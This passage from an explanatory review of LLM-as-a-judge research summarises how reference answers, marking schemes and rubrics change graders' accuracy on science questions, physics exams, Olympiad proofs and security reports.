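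On SciQ, a dataset of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and plausible replacements cut it from 99.1% to 77.1%. A verdict counts as accurate here when it agrees with the given reference. Larger judges were not consistently better than smaller ones. GPT-5, the newest judge tested, never lost more than 2.8 points, although Lee and colleagues write that all the judges dropped substantially. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random replacements, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

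Several other results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the drop. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference was the judge's own answer to the question. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Judges seem to override the reference most when they have firm beliefs about the subject.

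It would be natural to conclude that these judges ignore the key and grade from their own knowledge. The separate figures for the two kinds of response show something more complicated. These are for SciQ with random replacements, with two imaginary judges for comparison:

| Judge | True responses passed | Responses repeating the wrong key passed |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary judge that always follows the key | 0% | 100% |
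| Imaginary judge that always ignores the key | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 94.4% |

GPT-4o failed nearly every response. It behaved as though a response had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which almost no response can do when the two conflict. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B passed most responses that agreed with either the key or its own knowledge. Of the judges in the table, Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the key, but it still passed almost half of the responses that repeated the key's error.

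Random replacements also differ from most real mistakes in an answer key, which are believable. With the plausible replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o passed 60.5% of the responses that repeated the wrong key and 6.3% of the correct ones.

### Judges that follow a wrong key

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were much more likely to follow a false solution. The study used 1,151 questions from British school exams and university physics textbooks. GPT-3.5 had answered them for an earlier study, some correctly and some incorrectly. Three human markers set the reference marks, usually by majority vote.

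Five judges marked each response without a solution, with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by mechanically altering the official ones, for instance by multiplying a number by ten, doubling the main value or flipping a sign. The table gives each judge's average distance from the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The human markers' average distance from the reference mark was 0.051.

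| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every judge graded more accurately with the official solution than with none, and much less accurately with a false one. The false solution did the most harm to the grading of correct responses. On the 652 responses that humans had given full marks, the judges' average error was roughly 0.04 to 0.12 with the correct solution or none, and 0.29 to 0.60 with a false one. With the false solution, all five judges gave zero to five fully correct responses to questions worth several marks.

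The judges could still put the responses in a reasonable order. The rank correlation between their averaged marks and the human marks was 0.849 without a solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with a false one. Part of the reason may be that wrong responses had few marks to lose. Some false answer keys might therefore be tolerable when comparing two models, but not when deciding whether a particular piece of work is correct.

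Even a correct solution caused some grading errors, although it prevented others. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 responses that the humans had given zero. In one of them, GPT-3.5 had left atmospheric pressure out of the force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The correct solution reduced these cases to 2. However, with the solution, all five judges failed 12 responses that the humans had given full marks, up from 9 without it. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that judges use the solution as a stricter template and reject valid answers that don't match it. For example, the judges rejected an answer that gave a difference of 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4.

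The same researchers also had the judges mark 55 scripts of short physics essays. The rank correlation between the judges' marks and the average human mark was close to zero, with or without written guidance. The human markers hardly agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.054. Lin could not say whether the Taiwanese essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart, and suggested that human graders would have to decide. Human graders could not settle this if they agreed as little as the physics markers did.

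### Why the two findings differ

The swapped-reference study by Lee and colleagues and the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues appear to contradict each other partly because Lee and colleagues count a judge as correct when it follows a wrong key, while Yeadon and colleagues count this as an error.

The two studies' results also depend on different kinds of responses. In the physics study, grading suffers when a judge marks correct responses against a false solution. In the other study, GPT-4o also followed the false key in that situation, failing 85.5% of the correct responses to SciQ questions and 98.5% of those in PopQA, another of the four datasets. But it mostly failed false responses even when they matched a false key. The physics study hardly tests this case, since GPT-3.5 would rarely have made exactly the mistake that DeepSeek planted. The two studies therefore largely agree about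 correct responses marked against a wrong key, although judges such as Qwen-2.5-72B are exceptions.

The judge's confidence probably explains some of the remaining difference. Many SciQ answers are facts that a model has seen many times. A physics problem often needs a calculation, and the judges in the main physics experiment gave a mark without working anything out in writing. A judge that hasn't done the calculation has little reason to distrust the solution it is given. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemini was the most accurate judge without a solution and the least misled by a false one, but Grok was the second most accurate without a solution and the most misled.

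The wording of the prompt also matters. The physics prompt told judges to compare responses with the solution and mark strictly. It also told them to give credit for an alternative method if it was clearly correct, but they still marked down the five correct responses. In the swapped-reference study, GPT-4o dropped 48.7 points on SciQ with random replacements under the standard prompt, 34.1 under a prompt that told it to rely solely on the reference, and 74.3 under a prompt from earlier research. An instruction to set aside outside knowledge, like the one Shen and colleagues give their judge, may therefore make a judge follow the key more closely, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

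Reasoning before the verdict has no consistent effect. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, it overrode random SciQ references more often, and its drop grew to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, the drop shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points. In the physics study, the same kind of instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons without such an instruction, had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning.

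Newer judges may follow keys more closely. GPT-5 did so almost perfectly in one study, and in the other, GPT-5.2 was among the judges misled most by false solutions. Two models from one developer are weak evidence of a trend, but they are reason not to assume that a current judge will catch mistakes in the key just because GPT-4o caught some.

### When a key is worth following

A key improves a judge's verdicts only as far as the judge follows it. Suppose the judge follows the key on a share *d* of responses and otherwise relies on its own knowledge. If the key leads to the right verdict with probability *q*, and the judge's own knowledge does so with probability *b*, the share of correct verdicts is

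*dq* + (1 − *d*)*b*.

If the key is right 95% of the time (*q* = 0.95) and the judge is right 75% of the time without it (*b* = 0.75), a judge that follows the key half the time is right on 85% of responses, and one that always follows it is right on 95%. If the key is right only 70% of the time, the judge is most accurate when it ignores the key.

The formula assumes that a judge's own accuracy on a subject doesn't affect how often it follows the key. In the swapped-reference study, judges overrode the key mainly where they were confident in their own answers. This helps a judge whose confident answers are usually correct, because it relies on the key mainly where it needs help. A weak judge is rarely confident on hard questions, so it will probably follow the key on them. It then gains the most from a correct key but is also the least likely to detect a wrong one.

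GPT-4o tends to pass a response only if it matches both the key and the model's own knowledge. This has some appeal for an overseer who mainly fears accepting bad work, because the judge rejects the response when the two conflict, and someone can look into the case. But a correct response fails whenever either the key or the judge is wrong, and the approach protects against a bad key only on subjects covered by the model's knowledge.

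The physics results allow a rough estimate of what share of solutions can be false before a judge would mark more accurately with none. Claude's error was 0.120 without a solution, 0.065 with a correct one and 0.249 with a false one. If a share *f* of the solutions are false, its average error is 0.065(1 − *f*) + 0.249*f*, which reaches 0.120 when *f* is about 30%. The same calculation gives about 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 16% for GPT-5.2, 15% for Gemini and only 4% for Grok, which gained little from correct solutions. These limits apply to errors like the planted ones, which the researchers designed to be clearly different from the right answer. A solution with one minor wrong step would distort the marks less, but it would also be harder to spot.

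Experts make mistakes of this kind too. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labour, one criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour to progress. Another takes away 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. An obstetrician may see a difference between the two, but a judge that knows nothing about childbirth could easily apply both to the same sentence. The response would then lose a net 3 points for advice that the first criterion rewards.

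## What happens with proofs, where several routes are right?

Most of the exam and science questions discussed so far have an answer that a judge can match, but a proof may not. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any fixed positive integers *k* and *d*, the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* all exceed *d* when *n* is odd and large enough. The problem states the conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong. Other Olympiad problems do ask for an answer, such as all pairs of integers that satisfy a condition, but a response can give the right pairs after an invalid argument.

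Valid proofs of the same statement can differ in almost every line, so an answer key built from one worked solution may fit few of them. The open criterion "the proof is valid" fits them all, but the judge must check a long chain of steps.

### One Olympiad marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for the second problem of the same Olympiad. The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every real polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that *P* has a non-real root.

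The case *k* = 1 is quick. A real root *r* would make *x* − *r* a divisor of *P*, with coefficients 1 and −*r*. Neither is zero, since *P*(0) ≠ 0 rules out *r* = 0, so *P* has no real roots at all. For larger *k*, the worked solution assumes that every root is real and derives a contradiction in four steps:

1. Keep only *k* + 1 of the roots, so that *n* = *k* + 1, and write *P* as (*x* + *r*₁)(*x* + *r*₂)…(*x* + *r*ₙ). The numbers *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are all different and none is zero.
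2. Leave out one factor at a time. This gives *n* polynomials of degree *k*, and each must have a zero coefficient. The zero can't be the first or last coefficient, which leaves *n* − 2 positions. Two of the *n* polynomials must therefore have a zero in the same position (the pigeonhole principle).
3. Now leave out both of the factors involved, and call what remains *Q*, with coefficients *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. Multiplying *Q* by *x* + *r* makes the coefficient of *x*ᵐ equal to *b*ₘ₋₁ + *rb*ₘ. This is zero for two different values of *r*, so *b*ₘ and *b*ₘ₋₁ are both zero.
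4. Prove a lemma: a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct. For example, *x*³ − 1 has two zeros in the middle and only one real root.

The worked solution proves the lemma twice. In the first proof, Rolle's theorem guarantees that a derivative has a root between any two roots of the original function, so differentiating a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct gives another such polynomial. After enough differentiation, the two zero coefficients become the last two, which makes 0 a repeated root and contradicts the roots being distinct. The second proof uses Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of real roots by counting sign changes among the coefficients.

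The scheme awards points out of 7:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduction to *n* = *k* + 1 and set-up, or a full proof for *k* = 1 | 1 |
| Pigeonhole argument | 2 |
| Two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Lemma, by a complete Rolle or Descartes proof | 2 (1 if partial) |

The rubric also limits the total to 6 if the response doesn't justify the reduction, to 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, and to 3 if the response stops after the pigeonhole step. It deducts one point for a minor gap and gives no points for merely stating theorems.

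A judge can apply parts of this scheme by matching. It can look for a comparison of *n* polynomials with *n* − 2 positions and check whether the response stops there. The scheme also specifies that failing to use the fact that *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ is a minor gap. But the judge must decide for itself whether a Rolle proof is "complete", and whether a gap that the scheme doesn't list is minor or invalidates the proof of the lemma.

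Suppose a student proves the lemma with Newton's inequalities instead. If a polynomial's roots are real, distinct and nonzero, the square of each inner coefficient, after a standard rescaling, is greater than the product of its two neighbours. Two neighbouring coefficients therefore can't both be zero, since that would make 0 greater than 0, and the lemma follows. This proof is complete, but a judge that applies the checkpoint literally will withhold both points, which a judge able to recognise the inequalities will award. A proof that avoided the pigeonhole step could lose four of the seven points.

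### Six judges and 435 proofs

Ma and colleagues built a dataset, ProofBench, to find out what a judge needs to grade such proofs. They took 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025 and had three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each write one proof per problem, 435 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the official solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem. Five experts with competition experience graded the proofs, using the scheme as a detailed guide rather than a checklist, so a valid new method could earn full credit. On the 41% of proofs that two experts graded, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

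Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions: with no material specific to the problem, with the worked solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. In the first condition, the judge still had general descriptions of each band of marks, such as 5 or 6 for a largely correct proof with only minor issues. Because those descriptions are open criteria, the experiment also compares an open rubric with one that contains much of the answer.

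The table gives each judge's root mean square error (RMSE) in points out of 7. To calculate it, Ma and colleagues squared the differences between the judge's marks and the experts' marks, averaged the squares for each problem, took the square root, and then averaged the results over problems. A few large misses raise this figure more than many small ones.

| Judge | Neither | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
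|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.901 | 1.575 | 1.418 | 1.273 |
| GPT-5 | 1.919 | 1.617 | 1.350 | 1.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.397 | 2.177 | 1.502 | 1.696 |
| o4-mini | 2.276 | 1.858 | 1.636 | 1.816 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.273 | 3.187 | 1.682 | 1.735 |
| GPT-4o | 3.402 | 2.726 | 2.245 | 2.599 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 0.13 to 0.26 either side of these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise. The marking scheme helped every judge more than the worked solution did, and the gap was largest for R1. With neither document, R1 gave proofs 2.58 points too many on average. The worked solution reduced that only to 2.45, while the scheme reduced it to 0.42. With the scheme, R1 graded more accurately than o3 did with neither document.

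One likely reason is that a worked solution doesn't show how many points a partial proof should get. But the instructions also differed. The scheme prompts told the judge to list the checkpoints the proof had earned and add up the points, while the prompt with only the worked solution did not. R1 may have done better partly because it had to keep a tally. Testing a scheme of generic checkpoints, with no content from the solution, would have separated the effect of the tally from the effect of the scheme's content.

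R1's results are hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of judge matters far more than the material it receives. The scheme cut R1's error by 1.59 points, slightly more than the 1.50-point gap between the best and worst judges when they had neither document. The scheme also narrowed that gap to 0.90 points.

The R1 result is somewhat encouraging for an overseer who hopes a good scheme will make up for a weak judge, but the scheme didn't help every judge enough. In a further test, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open model, had an error of 4.404 with no specific material and 3.385 with the scheme. Even with the scheme, it gave more than three points too many on average.

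### How well a fresh scheme works

The experts graded with the same schemes that the judges received. A judge could therefore come closer to the experts' marks by learning how they divided up the points, without getting any better at the mathematics. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the worked solution with a different scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one replacement set from the same prompt as before, and o3 wrote another. (One table in the paper labels the original schemes "human", although Gemini wrote those too.)

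o3's error was 1.273 with the original schemes, 1.467 with Gemini's new schemes, 1.525 with its own new schemes, and 1.575 with only the worked solution. Compared with the worked solution alone, Gemini's schemes gave about 36% of the improvement that the original schemes did, and o3's gave about 17%. On average absolute error, which gives large misses less weight, the shares are 48% and 37%. Much of the original schemes' benefit to o3 came from using the same schemes as the graders.

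The test covered only o3, so we don't know whether this also holds for R1. The schemes helped R1 far more than they helped o3. R1 went from giving 2.45 points too many to giving 0.42 too many, and that change is probably too large to come only from knowing how the experts split the marks.

### Strict and flexible use of the scheme

A judge that has a scheme can apply it literally or flexibly. Ma and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for judges that had both documents. In the flexible version, they told the judge to match the steps of a different valid method to checkpoints with the same logical role. In the strict version, they told it to follow the scheme when assigning points, but also that other lines of reasoning could be valid. A third version gave only minimal guidance, and its RMSE was the same as the flexible version's or slightly higher. The table compares the flexible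 and strict versions.

| Judge | RMSE, flexible | RMSE, strict | Average over-marking, flexible | Average over-marking, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.273 | 1.420 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.696 | 1.581 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.816 | 1.718 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Flexible instructions worked better for o3, and strict ones worked better for the two weaker judges. Ma and colleagues infer that a strong judge can work out how the scheme applies to an unfamiliar proof, while a weaker one gives too much credit when the instructions are flexible.

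A simpler explanation fits the figures about as well. Strict instructions lowered all three judges' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points. That helps a judge that marks too generously and harms one that doesn't. All three judges also agreed less with the experts' rankings of the proofs under strict instructions, so strictness probably didn't make Gemini and o4-mini better at telling good proofs from bad.

The test also helps explain why most judges did no better with both documents than with the scheme alone. The scheme-only prompt told judges to follow the scheme exactly, while the standard prompt for both documents described it as advisory. Adding the worked solution had made Gemini and o4-mini less accurate, and strict instructions reversed a little over half of that loss. With strict use of both documents, o3 had an error of 1.420, almost the same as its 1.418 with the scheme alone, so its apparent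 gain from the worked solution may have come from the looser instructions.

The experiment has no separate results for proofs that took a different route from the official one. A lower average error under flexible instructions is consistent with fairer treatment of those proofs, but it isn't direct evidence of it.

### Errors in both directions

Ma and colleagues recommend a system called ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with both documents and flexible instructions. Its main version takes the median mark and has an average absolute error of 0.926 points. They also tested how well it picks the best proof, using 16 proofs that o3 wrote for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points, against 4.62 for the best available proofs. When o3 only labelled proofs correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48.

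ProofGrader overmarked 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs by more than one point and undermarked 12.2% by more than one point. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of these misgraded proofs by hand. Some of the overmarked proofs had sections and lemmas that closely followed the structure of the marking scheme, although their central claim was false. In one, o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly and then treated a whole range of values as satisfying it. In another, R1 claimed that a function is never negative, though simple counterexamples show that it can be. ProofGrader tends to treat such mistakes as missing justifications, even though they invalidate the argument.

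Proofs also lost marks for reasons unrelated to their validity. R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader penalized the abandoned attempt. In another case, o3 solved a geometry problem correctly with coordinates but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader treated everything after the slip as unjustified. Some responses lost marks twice for one error, first through missed checkpoints and then through a deduction.

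The schemes may encourage some of this. The experts who reviewed early drafts complained that many gave partial credit just for stating a lemma or formula. They also noticed that the drafts divided credit according to the steps of the official solution. For one problem, the model's scheme did this where the human examiner had given credit for how strong a bound the student proved. A student who proves a useful bound another way may therefore earn nothing under the model's scheme, even though the human scheme gives some credit for it.

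Without either document, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. One proof from the Putnam, a university competition, depended on an inequality that fails for some values. With the documents, o3 identified this error and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Having the documents also led o3 to give good proofs, those in the 5 to 7 range, 0.8 points more.

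### Why short exam answers came out differently

In Lin's exam study, the choice of judge hardly affected the marks, and detailed criteria added nothing once the judge had the official answer. ProofBench appears to contradict both findings, but the judge has to do different things in the two tasks.

A judge with a short official answer mostly has to compare two pieces of text, but a judge grading a proof has to find errors, which can be anywhere. A marking scheme lists what a correct proof contains, but it can't list every false claim that a wrong proof might make. In the Putnam case, the judge still had to find for itself where the inequality fails. Most of these problems are also too hard for the judges to solve. When o3 tried to solve them, it averaged under 3 points out of 7, whereas Lin's judges did well on the exam questions they graded.

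Differences in the studies' designs exaggerate the contrast. Lin's judges were similar in ability, whereas GPT-4o is far weaker at mathematics than o3. Lin also measured agreement between judges, not their accuracy.

Criteria for a short answer largely repeat the answer, so a judge loses little without them. A worked proof gives a judge much less guidance on how to mark an incomplete attempt, and most attempts in ProofBench were incomplete or wrong. The experts also used the same schemes, which added a further advantage that Lin's criteria could not have had, because no human graded the exam answers.

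### Flawed proofs that follow the scheme

ProofBench contains proofs that went wrong on their own. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, instead took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, chosen to cost particular points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 proofs, which two human annotators graded. Twenty models graded them with the worked solution and the scheme, and 14 of these also graded them with neither. (Versions of a model with and without reasoning count separately.)

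The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human marks and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The two annotators scored 0.76 against each other. These are the figures for six of the judges:

| Judge | Kappa, with | Kappa, without | RMSE, with | RMSE, without | Over-marking, with | Over-marking, without |
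|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2.11 | 2.80 | −0.62 | −1.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 0.96 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 2.77 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 3.07 | 2.28 | 1.90 | −0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 3.00 | 2.42 | 1.94 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.83 | 2.54 | 3.06 | 0.80 |

Ten of the 14 judges did better with the documents by kappa, but only seven did by RMSE. The documents raised 13 of the 14 judges' average marks, often to far above what the proofs deserved. In ProofBench, the same kind of material lowered all six judges' average marks.

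The difference probably comes from the proofs. A proof made by damaging the official solution still has text that matches nearly every line of the scheme, so a judge that looks for matches will find them. Ospanov and colleagues explain the poor results of smaller judges this way, saying that the scheme leads these judges to award most of the points on each line.

Their own test on ProofBench supports this explanation. Qwen3.5-9B, run without reasoning, overmarked ProofBench proofs by 1.98 points with neither document and by 1.11 with both. On proofs with planted errors, its overmarking rose from 0.63 to 3.23 when it had the documents. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, also run without reasoning, likewise gave lower marks on ProofBench and higher marks on the planted errors when it had the documents, but its overall error fell on both sets of proofs.

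Even a strong judge can spot an error and still misgrade the proof. In the sixth problem, about sharing out a ring of cupcakes, the correct solution matches people with groups of neighbouring cupcakes. The version with a planted error matched people with single cupcakes, which made the rest of the argument meaningless, and the human grade was 0. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the bad definition and deducted points for that line, but gave full credit for the later steps. Its most common mark over 16 attempts was 6. In another proof, it flagged an algebraic error but called it a typo and gave 7 every time, against a human grade of 5.

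Repeated grading doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. In 38 of the 48 cases, all 16 of Gemini's attempts agreed. Ospanov and colleagues did better by having the model, which still had the marking scheme, write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then assess each defence against the proof. This reduced Gemini's average over-marking from 1.38 to 0.34 points and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63.

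Every proof in this dataset follows the official route, apart from its errors, so the experiment can't show how the judges would treat a correct proof by another method.

### A judge that preferred the instructor's approach

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, did find judges marking down proofs that took unfamiliar routes, in an undergraduate computer science course on economics and computing. One graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini graded each of 30 students' answers to a proof question with five linked parts. In that system, two copies of o3-mini chose levels from the rubric, and a third picked the better judgment. The model had the rubric and the instructor's solution.

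The rubric had levels for different degrees of correctness, and graders had to decide, for instance, whether an error was major or minor. The rubric was therefore fairly open, and the instructor's solution supplied the answer separately. On the quality of the mathematics, the graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same level 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part of the question, the teaching assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time.

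The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip. Sometimes it compared an answer directly with the instructor's solution and chose a lower level because the student's approach was very different.

Mahinpei and colleagues don't report how often this last problem occurred, and they didn't test the model without the instructor's solution. The sharp drop on the final part may be due more to errors carried over from earlier parts. But an open rubric didn't stop the model from using the instructor's solution as an answer key. Someone who wants a judge to accept other routes has to consider everything the judge can see, including any worked solution supplied with the rubric.

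## What happens to responses the rubric's author did not foresee?

The author of a marking scheme for a proof knows that other proofs may exist, but in other kinds of work the author may not suspect that anything is missing. A correct response can then fail because the rubric demands something the task doesn't require, and a flawed one can pass because nobody wrote a criterion for its flaw. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up both situations using reports on computer security.

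### Security reports with planted flaws

Asgari and colleagues wrote full inventories of twelve imaginary cloud computing systems. Each system has two planted security problems that a report must include and several minor weaknesses that it may leave out. In one system, the planted problems are that anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files and that the storage account holding the folder keeps no log of who reads it. A correct report can omit that the backup account also keeps no log and that no account has a lock against accidental deletion.

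The researchers prepared two correct reports and four flawed ones for each system. The flawed reports omitted a problem, invented one, attributed one to the wrong account or exaggerated the consequences of one. A judge read the inventory, one report and a list of yes/no checks. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check, a rule called all-must-pass.

One of the researchers wrote six checks per system by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve from the inventory. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the hand-written checks passed 95.8% of correct reports and the generated ones passed 4.2%. Both lists caught every flawed report. With Haiku 5.5 or Opus as the judge, the hand-written checks still passed at least 95.8% of correct reports and the generated ones at most 4.2%. Merging the checks into one paragraph or having the judge score each from 1 to 5 made little difference.

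The generated checks required more than the task did, so they failed correct reports. For the payroll system, one check requires the report to recommend closing the folder to the public. Others require it to mention the missing locks and the missing log on the backup account. A report that only describes the two planted problems accurately, as the task requires, fails all of these checks.

The experiment shows what happens when an answer key contains too much. It doesn't show that open criteria are better than an answer key, because both lists are specific to their system and state most of the expected content.

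The comparison also favours the hand-written checks because their author knew which two problems each report had to contain. Opus had only the inventory, a short description of the kind of report, and an instruction to write exactly twelve checks. It wasn't told that advice was optional. Much of the gap may therefore come from the human author's knowledge of what counted as a good report, and a human with the same instructions as Opus might have made similar mistakes.

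A developer could easily overlook such a fault, because people often test judges on sets of mostly planted errors. Another Opus list, with about eight checks per system, passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, its verdicts are right about 89% of the time (0.1 × 5.6 + 0.9 × 98.6). On a balanced set they are right 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

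### How small errors multiply

Under all-must-pass grading, a report must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports pass. An author who inspected each check separately might find nothing wrong. Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks predicted the overall pass rate to within 2 points across twelve versions of their rubrics.

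Extra checks don't make the judge reject more correct reports if correct reports always meet them. Going from two of the hand-written checks to all six raised the share of flawed reports the judge caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Using just the four generated checks that Opus had ranked most important cut that share to 20.8%.

One remedy is to pass a report that misses only one check. In the ten-check example, about 60% of correct reports meet every check and another 32% miss exactly one, so 91% would pass. For the list with about eight checks per system, this change raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Having a model reword the checks in three rounds had left that share at 5.6%.

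The allowance also helps flawed reports pass, though Asgari and colleagues don't say how many it let through. In their published answers for the payroll system, the hand-written checks caught five flawed reports, four of which failed only one check. With one miss allowed, all four would pass, including the report that left out the logging problem. An allowance is therefore safer when several checks cover the same flaw than when only one does.

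### Open criteria can also be too strict

A criterion can be too strict without containing an answer. Asgari and colleagues showed this with *RAGTruth*, a dataset of responses that language models wrote from source texts, in which human annotators had marked the statements that the sources don't support. They took 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources, and had Opus write a single set of ten checks for all of them. One check is whether the response avoids conclusions that "go beyond what the source directly supports". None of the checks contains a fact from any source, so they are open criteria, although the judge can see the source.

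The table gives Sonnet's results with no checks and with lists of increasing length.

| Judge's instructions | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One question asks why Oracle has two chief executives. The passages report that the founder stepped down and named two successors. One response gave this as the reason. Annotators rated it faithful, but it failed two of the ten checks because the judge treated the reason as an unsupported inference. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some such inference. Only 33.8% of the faithful answers to questions passed all ten checks, compared with 48.8% of the faithful news summaries.

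When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of faithful responses passed. The requirements hadn't changed, so Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the aggregation rule. A judge that gives one overall verdict can decide that a borderline inference doesn't matter, but under the all-must-pass rule a single "no" fails the response.

The effect was smaller on *SummEdits*, a dataset of conversation summaries with human labels. Replacing an overall verdict with ten checks lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised the share of inconsistent summaries caught from 76.0% to 83.6%. Generic checks rarely require anything that a consistent summary lacks.

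### Omissions that no criterion covers

Without any checks, the judges were too lenient about omissions. When asked only whether each security report was "a correct findings report", all three passed every correct one. But Sonnet also passed every report that left out a planted problem, while Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%. The judges had the full inventory they needed to spot the omissions, but their instructions didn't tell them to look for any.

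Results depended heavily on the choice of judge and the pass mark when the criteria described completeness in general terms. In one condition, the judges scored each report from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and how easily someone could act on it. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. At that pass mark, Sonnet caught every report that left out a problem, but with a pass mark of 4 it passed 58.3% of them.

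Asgari and colleagues also tested omissions that a rubric's author could not have planned for. They added one more real weakness to each inventory, which the people who wrote the original checks had never seen. In the payroll system, the added weakness was that the backup account's access keys had not been changed for 400 days. A report that had been correct now omitted a real problem and should fail. The hand-written checks caught none of these twelve reports, because they covered only the problems their writers had planted.

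With Sonnet as the judge, a single open check caught all twelve new omissions. Opus had revised the rubric after seeing 36 reports on four of the systems, each with the correct verdict. It dropped the demand for advice and added this coverage check, which asks whether the report mentions every other weakness in the inventory apart from a few optional ones. With Sonnet, the revised rubric passed 83.3% of correct reports and caught every flawed one. With Haiku, it missed one of the twelve new omissions.

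Opus had seen the omissions for the four systems in the examples, along with their labels, so those were not really unforeseen. The other eight systems are a fairer test, and with Sonnet as the judge, the check caught the omission in all eight.

Like the criterion for factoring 8051, the coverage check works without stating the answer because the judge can do the checking. A judge with a complete inventory of weaknesses only has to compare it with the report. But someone who oversees a strong model will often have no such inventory, and a judge that had to find the weaknesses itself could apply the coverage check only as well as it could do the security work.

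### How revision removes an open check

Developers often ask a model to review and improve a rubric. Asgari and colleagues did this for four rounds without showing the model any more labelled reports. They told it to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. The table shows what happened to the coverage check and to the omissions it had caught.

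| Reviser | Effect on the coverage check | Unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | Deleted in nearly every system | 25.0% and 8.3% |
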